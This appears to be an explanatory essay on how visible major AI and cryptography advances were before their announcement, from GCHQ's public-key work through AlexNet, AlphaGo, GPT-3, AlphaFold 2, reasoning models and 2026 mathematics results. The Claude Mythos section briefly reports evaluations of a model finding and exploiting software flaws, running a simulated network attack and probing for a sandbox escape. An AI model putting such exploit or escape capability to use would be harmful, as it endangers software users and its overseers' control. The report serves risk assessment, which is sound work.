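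### Public-key cryptography: secret from the start

In the second case, public-key cryptography, there was no silence for outsiders to notice. Until the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, showed in an internal report that this was unnecessary in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. The receiver multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product, N. The sender turns the message into a number, m, raises it to the power N, divides the result by N and sends the remainder. Anyone who knows the two primes can easily recover m, but nobody has published an efficient way for an ordinary computer to do it without them.

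Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea of public-key cryptography in 1976. A year later, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found essentially the same method that Cocks had found at GCHQ in 1973. GCHQ revealed its work only in December 1997, when public-key cryptography was already protecting purchases on the internet. The agency had kept Cocks's result secret for 24 years but was ahead of the public for only about four.

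Outsiders had little chance of detecting the work. Hardly anyone outside intelligence agencies was studying the problem, so there was no drop in published papers to notice. Cocks needed no special equipment, and GCHQ seems to have made little practical use of the method, which was slow on the computers of the time.

### What carries over to AI?

An AI company that found a much better training method would at first be in a position like GCHQ's, with an idea that fits on a few pages. The company would need far more hardware to use the idea at full scale, as the Manhattan Project did. But a large AI company may already own the data centres it needs, while the Manhattan Project had to build its plants from nothing.

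A long lead seems less likely in AI, where several closely matched companies are working on the same problems. Their researchers also change jobs and talk to friends and reporters much more freely than GCHQ's staff could under Britain's secrecy laws. But AI companies have a stronger motive for secrecy than Joliot did. His group stood to lose credit and funding if it kept quiet, while a company can make money from a method its competitors don't have.

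Flerov's inference is harder to repeat. How much anyone should learn from silence depends on how often it would happen anyway:

odds after = odds before × P(silence if there is a secret advance) / P(silence if there is none)

Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 10% chance of a secret programme, and that such a programme would stop publication 90% of the time. If publication would stop only 2% of the time without a secret programme, seeing it stop raises the observer's estimate to 83%. If it would stop 75% of the time anyway, the estimate rises only to 12%. These numbers are invented, but AI today is closer to the second case, because companies already hold back research for commercial reasons. If a group suddenly stopped publishing on one topic but continued on everything else, that would be stronger evidence of a secret programme.

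We can't tell from cases like these how often secrecy succeeds, because any advance that an agency or company has hidden completely is missing from the record. We know about Cocks because GCHQ eventually chose to disclose his work.

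## Did published work foreshadow the big AI advances of 2012 to 2022?

The best-known AI advances of these years left a much fuller record than GCHQ's cryptography did, because their developers published their methods, usually within a year. Four of them show how much an attentive outsider could have seen in advance: an image-recognition program, a Go-playing program, a language model and a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. The ingredients of all four were public early, but far fewer people recognised what combining them would achieve.

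### AlexNet (2012)

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet at the University of Toronto and entered it in the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A program made an error on a photograph if the right category was not among its five best guesses. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3%, and the runner-up's was 26.2%.

AlexNet is a neural network, a program made of layers of simple units joined by adjustable weights. Its main components were already public:

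- Backpropagation, the standard way of adjusting the weights, had been widely known since 1986.
- Yann LeCun's group had used it in 1989 to train a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, to read handwritten digits.
- The ImageNet photographs had been available since 2009.
- In 2011 a Swiss group won a contest for recognising traffic signs with convolutional networks that it had trained on graphics chips.

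The Toronto team combined these on a larger scale, training a network with 60 million weights for about a week on two gaming graphics cards. The team also added refinements, including dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them.

Even the result was partly public before the contest. Hinton, Krizhevsky and three colleagues posted a paper on dropout in July 2012, three months before the organisers announced the winners. They reported a record score on ImageNet's 2010 photographs, using a network of the same general design as the winning entry.

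The winning error rate in the ImageNet contest fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, or 2.4 points in a year. AlexNet cut it by another 10.5 points in 2012. At the earlier rate, that would have taken 4.4 years, so AlexNet came about 3.4 years early. This estimate is rough because the trend is based on only two contests.

Most specialists knew the relevant ideas but did not expect them to work so well together. Sutskever later said that people "didn't believe large neural networks could be trained", a remark the pseudonymous essayist Gwern quotes in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). Sutskever thought the ideas were all there, but the field lacked data, computing power and the conviction that the combination would succeed. The doubters had good reason, though, because backpropagation had disappointed its advocates in the 1980s. Sutskever and his colleagues acknowledged this when they reprinted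 their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, and added that the cause became clear only twenty years later.

The ingredients had been visible for years, and a small group of neural-network researchers recognised their significance. A careful reader could have predicted the result as early as July, and everyone in the field knew it by October.

### AlphaGo (2015 to 2016)

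Go was an obvious place to try the same kind of network, since a Go position is like a picture. A player can open with any of 361 moves, too many for a computer to follow every line of play, and counting stones is a poor guide to who is winning. By 2014 the best programs had reached the level of strong amateurs using Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many quick, partly random games from a position and favours the moves that tend to win.

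Go programs lacked a good player's ability to judge a position at a glance. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, note that many researchers thought a computer could not learn this. Some evidence supported that view. Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, describe a 2003 network that imitated expert moves but kept losing to GNU Go, a free program of modest strength. The network's creators concluded that predicting moves was not enough for strong play.

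Both 2014 papers, which appeared in the same month, contradicted this. Clark and Storkey, at the University of Edinburgh, trained a network that predicted up to 44% of expert moves and consistently beat GNU Go. Maddison's team, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind or Google Brain, reached 55%, about as good as a strong amateur. Their network beat GNU Go in 97% of games without looking ahead.

The DeepMind paper also contained something close to a forecast. A small three-layer network won 3.4% of its games against GNU Go. A larger three-layer network won 62%, and networks with six, ten and twelve layers won 84%, 95% and 97%. Clark and Storkey likewise found that bigger networks almost always predicted better, and that this improvement had not reached a limit. Maddison and colleagues wrote that their overall aim was a strong Go program. They had already joined their network to a tree search,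 and the combination beat the network alone in 87% of games.

AlphaGo's developers made two main additions. They improved the move-predicting network by having it play against versions of itself, then used games from that self-play to train a second network to estimate who would win from any position. They also used a lot of hardware. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none. DeepMind announced the result in late January 2016, when *Nature* published the method. For more than three months, hardly anyone knew about the win except DeepMind's staff, Fan, a few witnesses and people at the journal.

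The first Go program dates from 1968, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, and AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. Programs took more than four decades to reach strong amateur level, then passed all the professionals within about three years. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo's earlier win over Fan Hui put it at least a decade ahead of the trend.

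The policy researcher Miles Brundage disagreed in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, an essay published by the Future of Life Institute. He pointed out that other Go programs were already improving through deep learning before AlphaGo, which narrows the gap between AlphaGo and earlier programs but doesn't close it. In 2011, the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in about four years. Progress then slowed, so a forecaster in early 2015 would probably have given a later date, but Brundage doubted that the date would have been ten years away. Like Christiano, he also pointed to DeepMind's resources, including over a dozen leading researchers and enough computers to run AlphaGo's strongest version across many machines.

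DeepMind's own tests help to settle part of this. The Elo system rates players so that a difference of d points gives the stronger one an expected score of

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

Crazy Stone, the best earlier program, was rated about 1,930. AlphaGo was rated about 2,180 on a single computer with one graphics chip, 2,740 with two chips, and 3,170 on a network of machines with 280. The one-chip version would score about 81% against Crazy Stone, and the two-chip version about 99%. The hardware AlphaGo used during a game explains some of its strength, but not most of the jump. Brundage's point does apply to the hardware and staff DeepMind needed to develop AlphaGo, so a jump of a few years seems more defensible than a jump of a decade.

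The key ingredients were therefore public ten months before the match with Fan, and a specialist who read the two papers had good reason to expect much stronger programs. The result of the match stayed hidden for several months, and even after it came out, not everyone saw its significance. Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, predicted that he would beat AlphaGo by at least four games to one, but he lost four games to one in March 2016.

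### From the Transformer to GPT-3 (2017 to 2020)

In June 2017 eight Google researchers published the Transformer, a neural network design whose efficiency advantage over earlier designs grows with scale. It lets a network relate every word in a passage directly to every other word, and it suits chips that do many calculations at once. The design was fully public, and rival companies soon adopted it.

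That December, a team at the Chinese company Baidu published evidence that building bigger systems would bring better results. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) tested translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition. In all four, error fell along a power law as they trained on more data, so each doubling of the data cut the error by roughly the same proportion.

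Several companies then built larger and larger Transformers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, traces this growth by number of *parameters*, a network's adjustable weights.

| Date | Model | Company | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | GPT | OpenAI | 0.1 billion |
| October 2018 | BERT | Google | 0.3 billion |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1.5 billion |
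| September 2019 | Megatron-LM | Nvidia | 8 billion |
| October 2019 | T5 | Google | 11 billion |
| February 2020 | Turing-NLG | Microsoft | 17 billion |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion |

In January 2020 OpenAI published a curve that anyone could extend. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how well Transformers of many sizes predict the next piece of text. With enough data, the error L of a model with N parameters was close to

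L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076

where N_c is a constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the error by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95. They found no sign of the trend bending at the largest sizes they tried, and they expected larger models to keep improving. All ten of them are also among the 31 authors of the GPT-3 paper, so outsiders had, four months early, the same kind of curve that OpenAI's own researchers were working from.

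GPT-3 had nearly the same design as GPT-2 and more than a hundred times as many parameters. Its error landed almost exactly on the curve, so it was not a jump by that measure. It was a small jump in size, arriving about half a year ahead of the trend. The record parameter count had grown about 170-fold in the 20 months to February 2020. At that rate, the next tenfold increase would have taken about nine months, rather than the three to four it took.

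Some of GPT-3's abilities were much harder to foresee. When a user typed a few examples of a task, it could often complete the next one correctly without further training. Brown and colleagues tested this on arithmetic with eight models of different sizes. The second largest, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit addition and subtraction right about half the time and every other kind of problem less than 10% of the time. GPT-3, the largest, got 100% on two-digit addition and 80% on three-digit addition. Nobody could have predicted those results by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. Kaplan and colleagues had warned in January that smooth improvement in prediction error "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability".

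OpenAI's staff presumably knew these results first, perhaps along with some people at Microsoft, which supplied the computers. The project's funding was public, since Microsoft had announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI in July 2019.

### Why most readers missed it

The curve forecast GPT-3's prediction error, which few people cared about, but nobody had a formula for turning that error into an ability to do arithmetic or write a news article. Gwern, who followed this research closely, knew of no one who had predicted quantitatively what GPT-3 would be able to do. Scores on standard tests did not help much either, because they did not show how flexible the model was.

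Some published evidence also suggested that larger models would bring little improvement. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, doubling model size had recently improved results by only 1.5%. Another research group concluded in 2020 that adding more and more hardware and data "is not the path forward". GPT-3 then raised the LAMBADA record from 68% to 86%. Gwern admitted that, despite the papers on scaling, he had expected gains to fall below the trend before models reached 100 billion parameters.

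Acting on the curve was also expensive. *The Scaling Hypothesis* puts the cost of training GPT-3 at about $5 million, which was a lot for a machine-learning experiment but very little for a company like Google. Gwern thought that Google's laboratories had the staff and equipment to build such a model but that they did not believe scale alone would get them very far. Three months after GPT-3 came out, Gwern knew of no other new model of the same ordinary type that was as large as Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter one.

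The GPT-3 paper appeared on 28 May 2020 "to no fanfare and much scoffing", as Gwern recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), an enthusiastic user of GPT-2 who worked with language models, called the paper disappointing and GPT-3 "just a bigger GPT-2". This view was reasonable, because on many of the tests scores seemed to have levelled off well below those of smaller models with specialised training. In nostalgebraist's experience, a few days spent preparing examples for a specific job gave better results than any general-purpose model.

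Kokotajlo, who would later warn about secret AGI projects, replied that this missed the point, because the GPT-2 paper had implied that the same design would become more capable and more general as it grew, and GPT-3 had confirmed it. Another commenter asked what nostalgebraist would have predicted for a model with 175 billion parameters. Nostalgebraist answered that it would perform better, as a simple extension of the existing trend. Both sides had read the same paper and roughly agreed on the trend but disagreed about whether it mattered.

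Interest in GPT-3 widened after OpenAI began letting selected customers use it in June, two weeks after the paper was published. Participants in a workshop later that year thought it remarkable that its abilities came merely from a larger model and more data, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). Many of the people who came to see GPT-3 as important did so only after its release, because they or others had tried it.

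GPT-3 is the clearest case of an advance whose ingredients were public before people recognised their significance. The public learned of the result only two weeks before the model's release.

### AlphaFold 2 (2020)

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists had tried for decades to predict that shape from its amino acid sequence. Since 1994 they have measured their progress in a contest called CASP, held every two years. Organisers collect proteins whose shapes experimenters have worked out but not yet published, and give teams only the sequences. Independent assessors score each prediction from 0 to 100, roughly by how much of the protein is in the right place. Random guesses get about 20, and a prediction above 90 has most of the fine detail right.

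DeepMind first entered CASP, the protein structure prediction contest, in 2018. Its program, AlphaFold, gave the best prediction for about a third of the proteins, and the company explained the method well enough for many groups to reproduce it. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a systems biologist who works on the problem, thought this result was within the normal range of academic progress, though on the fast side.

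DeepMind built a new version, AlphaFold 2, for the 2020 contest. Its median score was 92.4, and it did best on 88 of the 97 proteins. AlQuraishi describes his surprise in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*. After the 2018 contest, he had expected a median between 70 and 90 in 2022, and scores above 90 for most proteins only in the late 2020s. When he heard that DeepMind was going to declare the problem solved, he assumed that it had scored about 80.

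AlphaFold 2 therefore arrived seven or eight years early, judged by his own forecast rather than by any measured trend. Others were surprised too. A researcher who had chosen structure prediction as a doctoral topic wrote on Blopig, a research blog, that probably nobody had expected a solution so quickly. AlQuraishi says in *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It* that many people at the contest's online meeting were in denial. John Moult, who organised the contest, told the meeting that DeepMind had largely solved the problem.

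AlphaFold 2 also had published precursors. AlQuraishi credits a 2016 paper by Jinbo Xu with deep learning's first real impact on protein structure prediction. Most programs at the time compared a protein with its evolutionary relatives, reduced the comparison to summary statistics, and used those to estimate distances within the protein. A separate step then turned the distances into a shape. AlQuraishi and a group led by John Ingraham had each shown how to train a single network to go from the input to the final shape, although neither program was competitive. AlphaFold 2 used this approach, but worked directly with the sequences of related proteins. It used attention, the Transformer's central mechanism, to weight some sequences more heavily than others, and refined its prediction over many rounds. AlQuraishi considered this part new, with only simpler precedents.

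The contest made AlphaFold 2's results public before its method. Teams made their predictions between May and July 2020, according to the copy of DeepMind's paper in HackerNoon's *AI Can Now Predict Protein Shapes With Near Perfect Accuracy*. Organisers and some specialists, including AlQuraishi, knew the scores before the announcement on 30 November. DeepMind gave almost no technical detail in its talk at the meeting, and AlQuraishi accused the company of falling short of academic standards. The full method and the code came out only in July 2021, so for more than seven months after the announcement hardly anyone outside DeepMind knew exactly how AlphaFold 2 worked.

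A blind contest can do this because nobody has to trust the company. DeepMind could not have seen the answers in advance or picked only its best examples. AlQuraishi had worried that the proteins might be unusually easy that year, but the organisers measured their difficulty and found them harder than those in the previous few contests. CASP still depended on DeepMind choosing to enter, and it gave the public no news between contests.

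Anyone in the field could see most of the ingredients, but almost nobody correctly judged how close they were to a solution, not even a specialist whose own research was one of those ingredients. Once the scores were out, specialists accepted the result's significance far faster than they had accepted GPT-3's. They had about seven months' notice before they could run the program themselves.

### What the four cases share

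In each case, a closely related but weaker system was public before the famous one. AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 had precursors from the same company. AlphaGo's came one year earlier and AlphaFold 2's came two years earlier. This fits Christiano's expectation that a slightly worse version comes first, but not his further claim that people would take notice of it.

People understood a result much faster when specialists already trusted the test behind it. ImageNet, professional Go and CASP were such tests, so strong results on them were hard to dismiss. GPT-3 had dozens of scores but no agreed test of general usefulness, and informed people argued about whether it was an advance at all. A new kind of AI ability may well cause the same confusion, even if the company that develops it publishes everything.

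None of the developers seems to have hidden a result for more than about half a year. But they had reasons to publish, which a company with a decisive advance might not have. Academics wanted credit, DeepMind wanted papers in *Nature*, and OpenAI was looking for customers. We therefore can't infer from these cases how long a company would stay silent if silence were more profitable.

These cases are also chosen with hindsight. Anyone who works backwards from a famous success will nearly always find a precursor, because new technology rarely comes from nothing. The chance that a successful advance had a visible precursor may be close to 100%, but a government watching for the next advance needs to know the chance that a visible, promising idea will lead to one, which is far lower.

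The Transformer was published in 2017, but an outsider would have found it hard to tell how important it would become. It was one of about 680 papers at that year's main machine-learning conference, and it won none of the three best-paper awards. A few months after it first appeared, Hinton, by then famous for AlexNet, published a new design called capsule networks. Newspapers covered it, and an outsider had at least as much reason to notice it as the Transformer, but it has had little influence on the models that companies build today.

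Gwern similarly argues that before GPT-3, a sceptic could reasonably have doubted that a network could become intelligent in practice just by learning to predict text. The argument for the idea was logically sound, but so were the arguments for many other universal learning methods that never worked in practice, some of which would need a computer larger than the universe.

Hindsight also changes what people think they or others predicted. After the 2020 contest, some people on Twitter quoted AlQuraishi's 2018 essay as proof that he had foreseen AlphaFold 2. He replied that he most certainly had not. If he had not written down his dates and scores at the time, their account might have become the accepted one.

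A fairer study would take all the promising papers from a given year and ask specialists to pick the important ones before anyone knew the outcome. It would count false alarms as well as successes. Specialists would probably pick the ImageNet and Go papers, which already included strong results on hard problems. The Transformer paper would be harder to pick because its experiments were mainly about translation.

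## Could outsiders see the advances of 2023 to 2026 coming?

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it left all three out of the technical report, citing competition and safety. Other leading American companies also became more secretive, so outsiders had less published work to help them anticipate the next four advances. They learned more from leaks, contests and results that companies announced without releasing the models.

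### Reasoning models (2024 to 2025)

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, its first reasoning model, and published test results for the full version. The full o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics contest for American high-school students, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's best non-reasoning model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored about 51% and the full o1 scored 77%.

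Three papers had already described most of the approach:

- In January 2022, Google researchers introduced chain-of-thought prompting. If a prompt includes examples of problems worked out step by step, a large enough model writes out its own steps too. This raised one model's score on primary-school word problems from 18% to 57%.
- In March 2022, a team from Stanford and Google published STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner. The model attempts problems in writing. Researchers keep the attempts that reach the right answer, train the model on them, and repeat the process with the improved model.
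- In May 2023, OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Its researchers paid people to judge about 800,000 individual steps in mathematical solutions, then used those judgements to train a second model to do the same. By generating many solutions and choosing the one this second model rated highest, they solved 78% of a sample of contest problems.

A careful reader could have guessed the method behind OpenAI's o1, which was to train a model on its own successful reasoning with far more compute. But nobody had published evidence of how well that would work at large scale. OpenAI had that evidence and shared it the day it released o1. Its graphs showed o1's AIME score rising steadily each time OpenAI multiplied the amount of reinforcement learning or the time the model spent on a problem. OpenAI left the amounts of compute off the graphs.

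Outsiders had heard about the project ten months before OpenAI released o1. On 22 November 2023, days after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, Reuters reported that some of the company's researchers had warned the board in a letter about a powerful discovery. Reuters also described a project called Q*, which could solve mathematical problems at about the level of a primary-school pupil. The reporters had not seen the letter, and a source told The Verge that the board never received one. Altman later called the story an "unfortunate leak". In July 2024, Reuters reported that the project was now called Strawberry, and one of its sources compared the method to STaR, a training technique published in 2022.

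The Q* rumour was broadly right, but outsiders would have struggled to see why it mattered. GPT-4 could already solve about 92% of a standard set of primary-school maths problems, so what Q* could reportedly do sounded unremarkable. There were also false alarms. Two months before the Q* story, Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had achieved AGI internally, then explained that he was joking.

Even after o1 came out, many people misjudged how fast AI was improving. In November 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg all reported that larger pre-training runs were bringing smaller gains than companies had hoped. The reports may well have been right about pre-training, and Reuters described reasoning models as a way around the problem. A month later, o3 scored 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems on which earlier models had scored below 2%. GPT-4o had scored 5% on Chollet's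 ARC-AGI benchmark, and o3 scored 76%, or 88% with much more computing time.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, almost four months after announcing it. Epoch AI, the research group that created FrontierMath, tested the released version, which scored only about 10%. This version differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December and probably used less computing time on each problem. Outsiders therefore couldn't fully check the December result even after the release.

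The Chinese company DeepSeek made the method public on 20 January 2025, in its paper on a model called R1. The central step is simple. The model writes several solutions to a problem whose answer a computer can check, and each solution gets a reward r, say 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. DeepSeek then scores solution i against the others:

A = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right attempt scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the reasoning in the right attempts more likely and the reasoning in the wrong ones less likely. An experimental version trained this way, without human examples of reasoning, went from 16% to 71% on the AIME.

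DeepSeek also tried judging individual steps, as OpenAI had in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, and searching through a tree of possible steps, as AlphaGo did with moves. Neither worked well enough to keep. Many outsiders had guessed that Q* involved one or both, so even people who had read the relevant papers could easily have expected the wrong methods to succeed.

DeepSeek put a preview of its reasoning model online ten weeks after o1 came out, and released the finished model and paper about four months after o1. The published ingredients were clearly enough for a strong team to build such a model. But DeepSeek also knew that the approach worked, which nobody outside OpenAI knew in 2023.

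Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimated that, on some benchmarks, the move to reasoning was as big an improvement as the Transformer, equivalent to using roughly ten times more training compute. If effective compute was otherwise growing tenfold a year, that is a jump of about one year. The estimate applies mainly to subjects like mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It also counts only training compute, although reasoning models need much more compute than ordinary ones to answer each question.

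The ingredients of reasoning models were therefore mostly public, and a minority of researchers recognised that they were important. Vague rumours of the result circulated for ten months, but hardly anyone outside OpenAI knew how good o1 was until it went on sale.

### The Mathematical Olympiad (July 2025)

In the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, contestants have nine hours over two days to write proofs for six problems worth 42 points in total. In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that two specialised programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. People had first translated the problems into a formal language, and the programs spent up to three days on some of them.

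On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had scored 35 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for gold. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same score for an advanced version of its Gemini model. Both models read the problems in ordinary English and wrote their proofs within the contest's time limit. The Olympiad's markers graded Google's proofs, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's.

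OpenAI published its model's proofs and some facts about how the model had produced them. It was a general-purpose reasoning model, not designed for the Olympiad, and it had no internet access or other tools. The researchers credited new techniques for reinforcement learning and for using more computing time per problem. They said OpenAI would not release a model this good at mathematics for several months. They did not disclose the model's size, its training compute or how they had rewarded it for good proofs. The missing detail about rewards matters most, because DeepSeek's published method needs an answer that a computer can check, which a proof in English doesn't provide.

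People who judged by released models would have expected private models to score much lower on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad than they did. MathArena, an academic project that tests models on new contests, gave the problems to the best models available. The highest score was 13 points, below the 19 needed for a bronze medal. But within days, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang reported that the top scorer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could solve five of the six problems. They had it write a proof, look for mistakes and try again in a loop, and gave it small hints on two problems. Part of the gap between public and private models therefore came from how people were using the public ones.

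Noam Brown, one of the researchers behind OpenAI's Olympiad result, wrote that staff at a leading company usually know about such abilities months before anyone else, but that this one had surprised many of his colleagues. Outsiders learned of it almost as soon as those colleagues did, and well before they could use the model. They could see only some of what had gone into it. Most people in the field understood the result immediately because they already trusted the Olympiad as a test, as they had Go and protein structure prediction.

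### Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026)

Mythos Preview is the first of these cases in which the company withheld a model from general sale largely because of what it could do. Anthropic staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour safety review, and the company announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. In the accompanying *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic described "a striking leap" in scores on many tests.

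On 26 March, Fortune reported that Anthropic had accidentally left a draft announcement in an online data store that anyone could open. The draft described a model with unusually strong cyberattack abilities. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing a new model and called it a step change. The leak came twelve days before Anthropic announced the model, but a month after staff had started using it.

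A few outsiders knew more. METR, Epoch AI and some government organisations tested the model before its release, and a few outside users tried early versions.

The leap was clearest in cybersecurity. Mythos could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write programs that exploited them, with little human help. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had helped Anthropic and the browser maker Mozilla find flaws in Firefox, but it had turned them into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos did so reliably, in a test that left out some of the browser's defences. It was also the first leading model to complete a simulated attack on a company's network that would have taken an expert more than ten hours. It failed in a simulation of industrial control systems, and it found no new way out of a properly configured and fully updated sandbox,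 a sealed environment for running untrusted programs.

A weaker precursor was therefore public. Anyone could read in early 2026 that Opus 4.6 was good at finding flaws and bad at exploiting them. The ability to exploit flaws made the difference, because an AI that can only find them is of limited use to an attacker. An outsider could have guessed that this ability would arrive eventually, but had little way of knowing when.

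#### How far above the trend was it?

Anthropic tried to measure whether Mythos broke the trend of its earlier models. It adapted an index from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. In a simple form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how sharply scores rise with ability. This has the same shape as the Elo formula for Go players, with benchmarks as the opponents. Anthropic estimated C for about 300 models, drew one straight line through its best earlier models and another through its recent ones, and divided the second slope by the first. The answer was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the first line stopped.

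Converting a ratio of slopes into a jump in years requires knowing how long the faster progress lasted. If progress runs at R times the old rate for T years, the extra progress equals (R − 1)T years at the old rate. For example, if the faster period lasted six months (an invented figure), the jump would be about five months at the low end of Anthropic's range and about twenty months at the high end.

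Even the ratio is uncertain, because it depends on a handful of models and few benchmarks were hard enough to measure how good Mythos was. Anthropic did check whether each earlier model would also have looked like a break in the trend when it was new. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day, it says that the gap between Mythos and Opus 4.6 is larger than the gaps between previous releases. An outsider could apply the method to public benchmarks, but most of the benchmarks Anthropic used are private.

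#### What caused it?

Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to advances by its human researchers. It interviewed those involved, who confirmed that AI models had not helped them much. The company acknowledges that this is its most direct evidence but also the evidence it can least support in public, because the details are too sensitive to publish. It gave external reviewers some additional information.

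The explanation is plausible, since the models available at the time were weaker. But people who have made a discovery may underestimate how much their tools helped, and nobody outside can check the interviews. People can also overestimate a model's contribution. Anthropic says that in the first weeks of internal use, staff claimed several times that Mythos had achieved a major research result independently, but each contribution turned out to be smaller than it first seemed, or of a different kind.

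Anthropic's figures also give a rough idea of how much Mythos might speed up the development of its successors. Technical staff estimated that it made them about four times as productive. The company thinks that doubling the overall pace of progress would take about ten times that uplift, or roughly fortyfold, partly because researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If the pace of progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, the exponent is log 2/log 40, or about 0.19, and a fourfold uplift makes progress only about 1.3 times as fast.

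Almost everything else about the training remains private. Anthropic discloses that the data included public web pages, private datasets and text generated by other models, and that the model went through substantial post-training, but this is true of nearly every leading model. The public documents omit the model's size, its training compute and the nature of the research advance, and Anthropic removed some passages from its risk report to protect commercial secrets.

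Anthropic itself had more warning, because it noticed early in training that the model was likely to be very capable. It arranged the safety review for that reason. It then gave access only to organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they used the model solely for cybersecurity.

Outsiders could not see the main ingredient of Mythos, so they could not recognise its significance. Mythos is therefore the least visible of the eight cases, and it is also the closest to a decisive advance.

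### Mathematics in 2026

AI companies have been far more open about their models' mathematical results. In February, OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems from leading mathematicians, and shared its attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in geometry about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, a question Paul Erdős posed in 1946. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* recounts.

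In August, OpenAI published solutions or partial solutions to ten more problems in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. It credited an internal version of Astra, which it called its next major model, and estimated that finding all ten would have cost about $2,000 at its ordinary prices. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about five weeks later, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). Anyone following the mathematics therefore had advance notice of what the new product could do, because OpenAI chose to publish the results before the release.

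#### The August result on the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about the points where the zeta function equals zero, which determine how the prime numbers are distributed. Each relevant zero has a coordinate called its real part, which lies between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that it is always exactly ½. If no zero has a real part above θ, then a standard formula for the number of primes below x is wrong by at most about x^θ. A smaller θ means a tighter limit on the error, and ½ is the smallest value possible.

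On 10 August 2026, Anthropic reported that an unreleased research version of Claude had made progress on a question related to the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have a real part of ½. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of the zeros, and Claude raised that figure to 67.2%. A staff member who was not a mathematician had asked it to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas without success. After some encouragement, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which tested ideas numerically and reviewed each other's work.

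Anthropic wrote in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) that it did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said more bluntly that the problem was no closer to a solution than a week earlier.

Both were reasonable statements about the mathematics. Raising the percentage would not have led to a proof, because even 100%, in the mathematical sense used here, would allow infinitely many exceptions. The proof that came in November also appears to use a different approach. But the August result was also evidence about the model, which had found a large improvement on a famous problem almost by accident. Anyone predicting the next result needed to consider what else such a model could find, as well as where this technique might lead.

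#### The October release

On 6 October, OpenAI released a much larger collection of mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes the model only as an "internal frontier model". The collection contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and most results took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive subscription.

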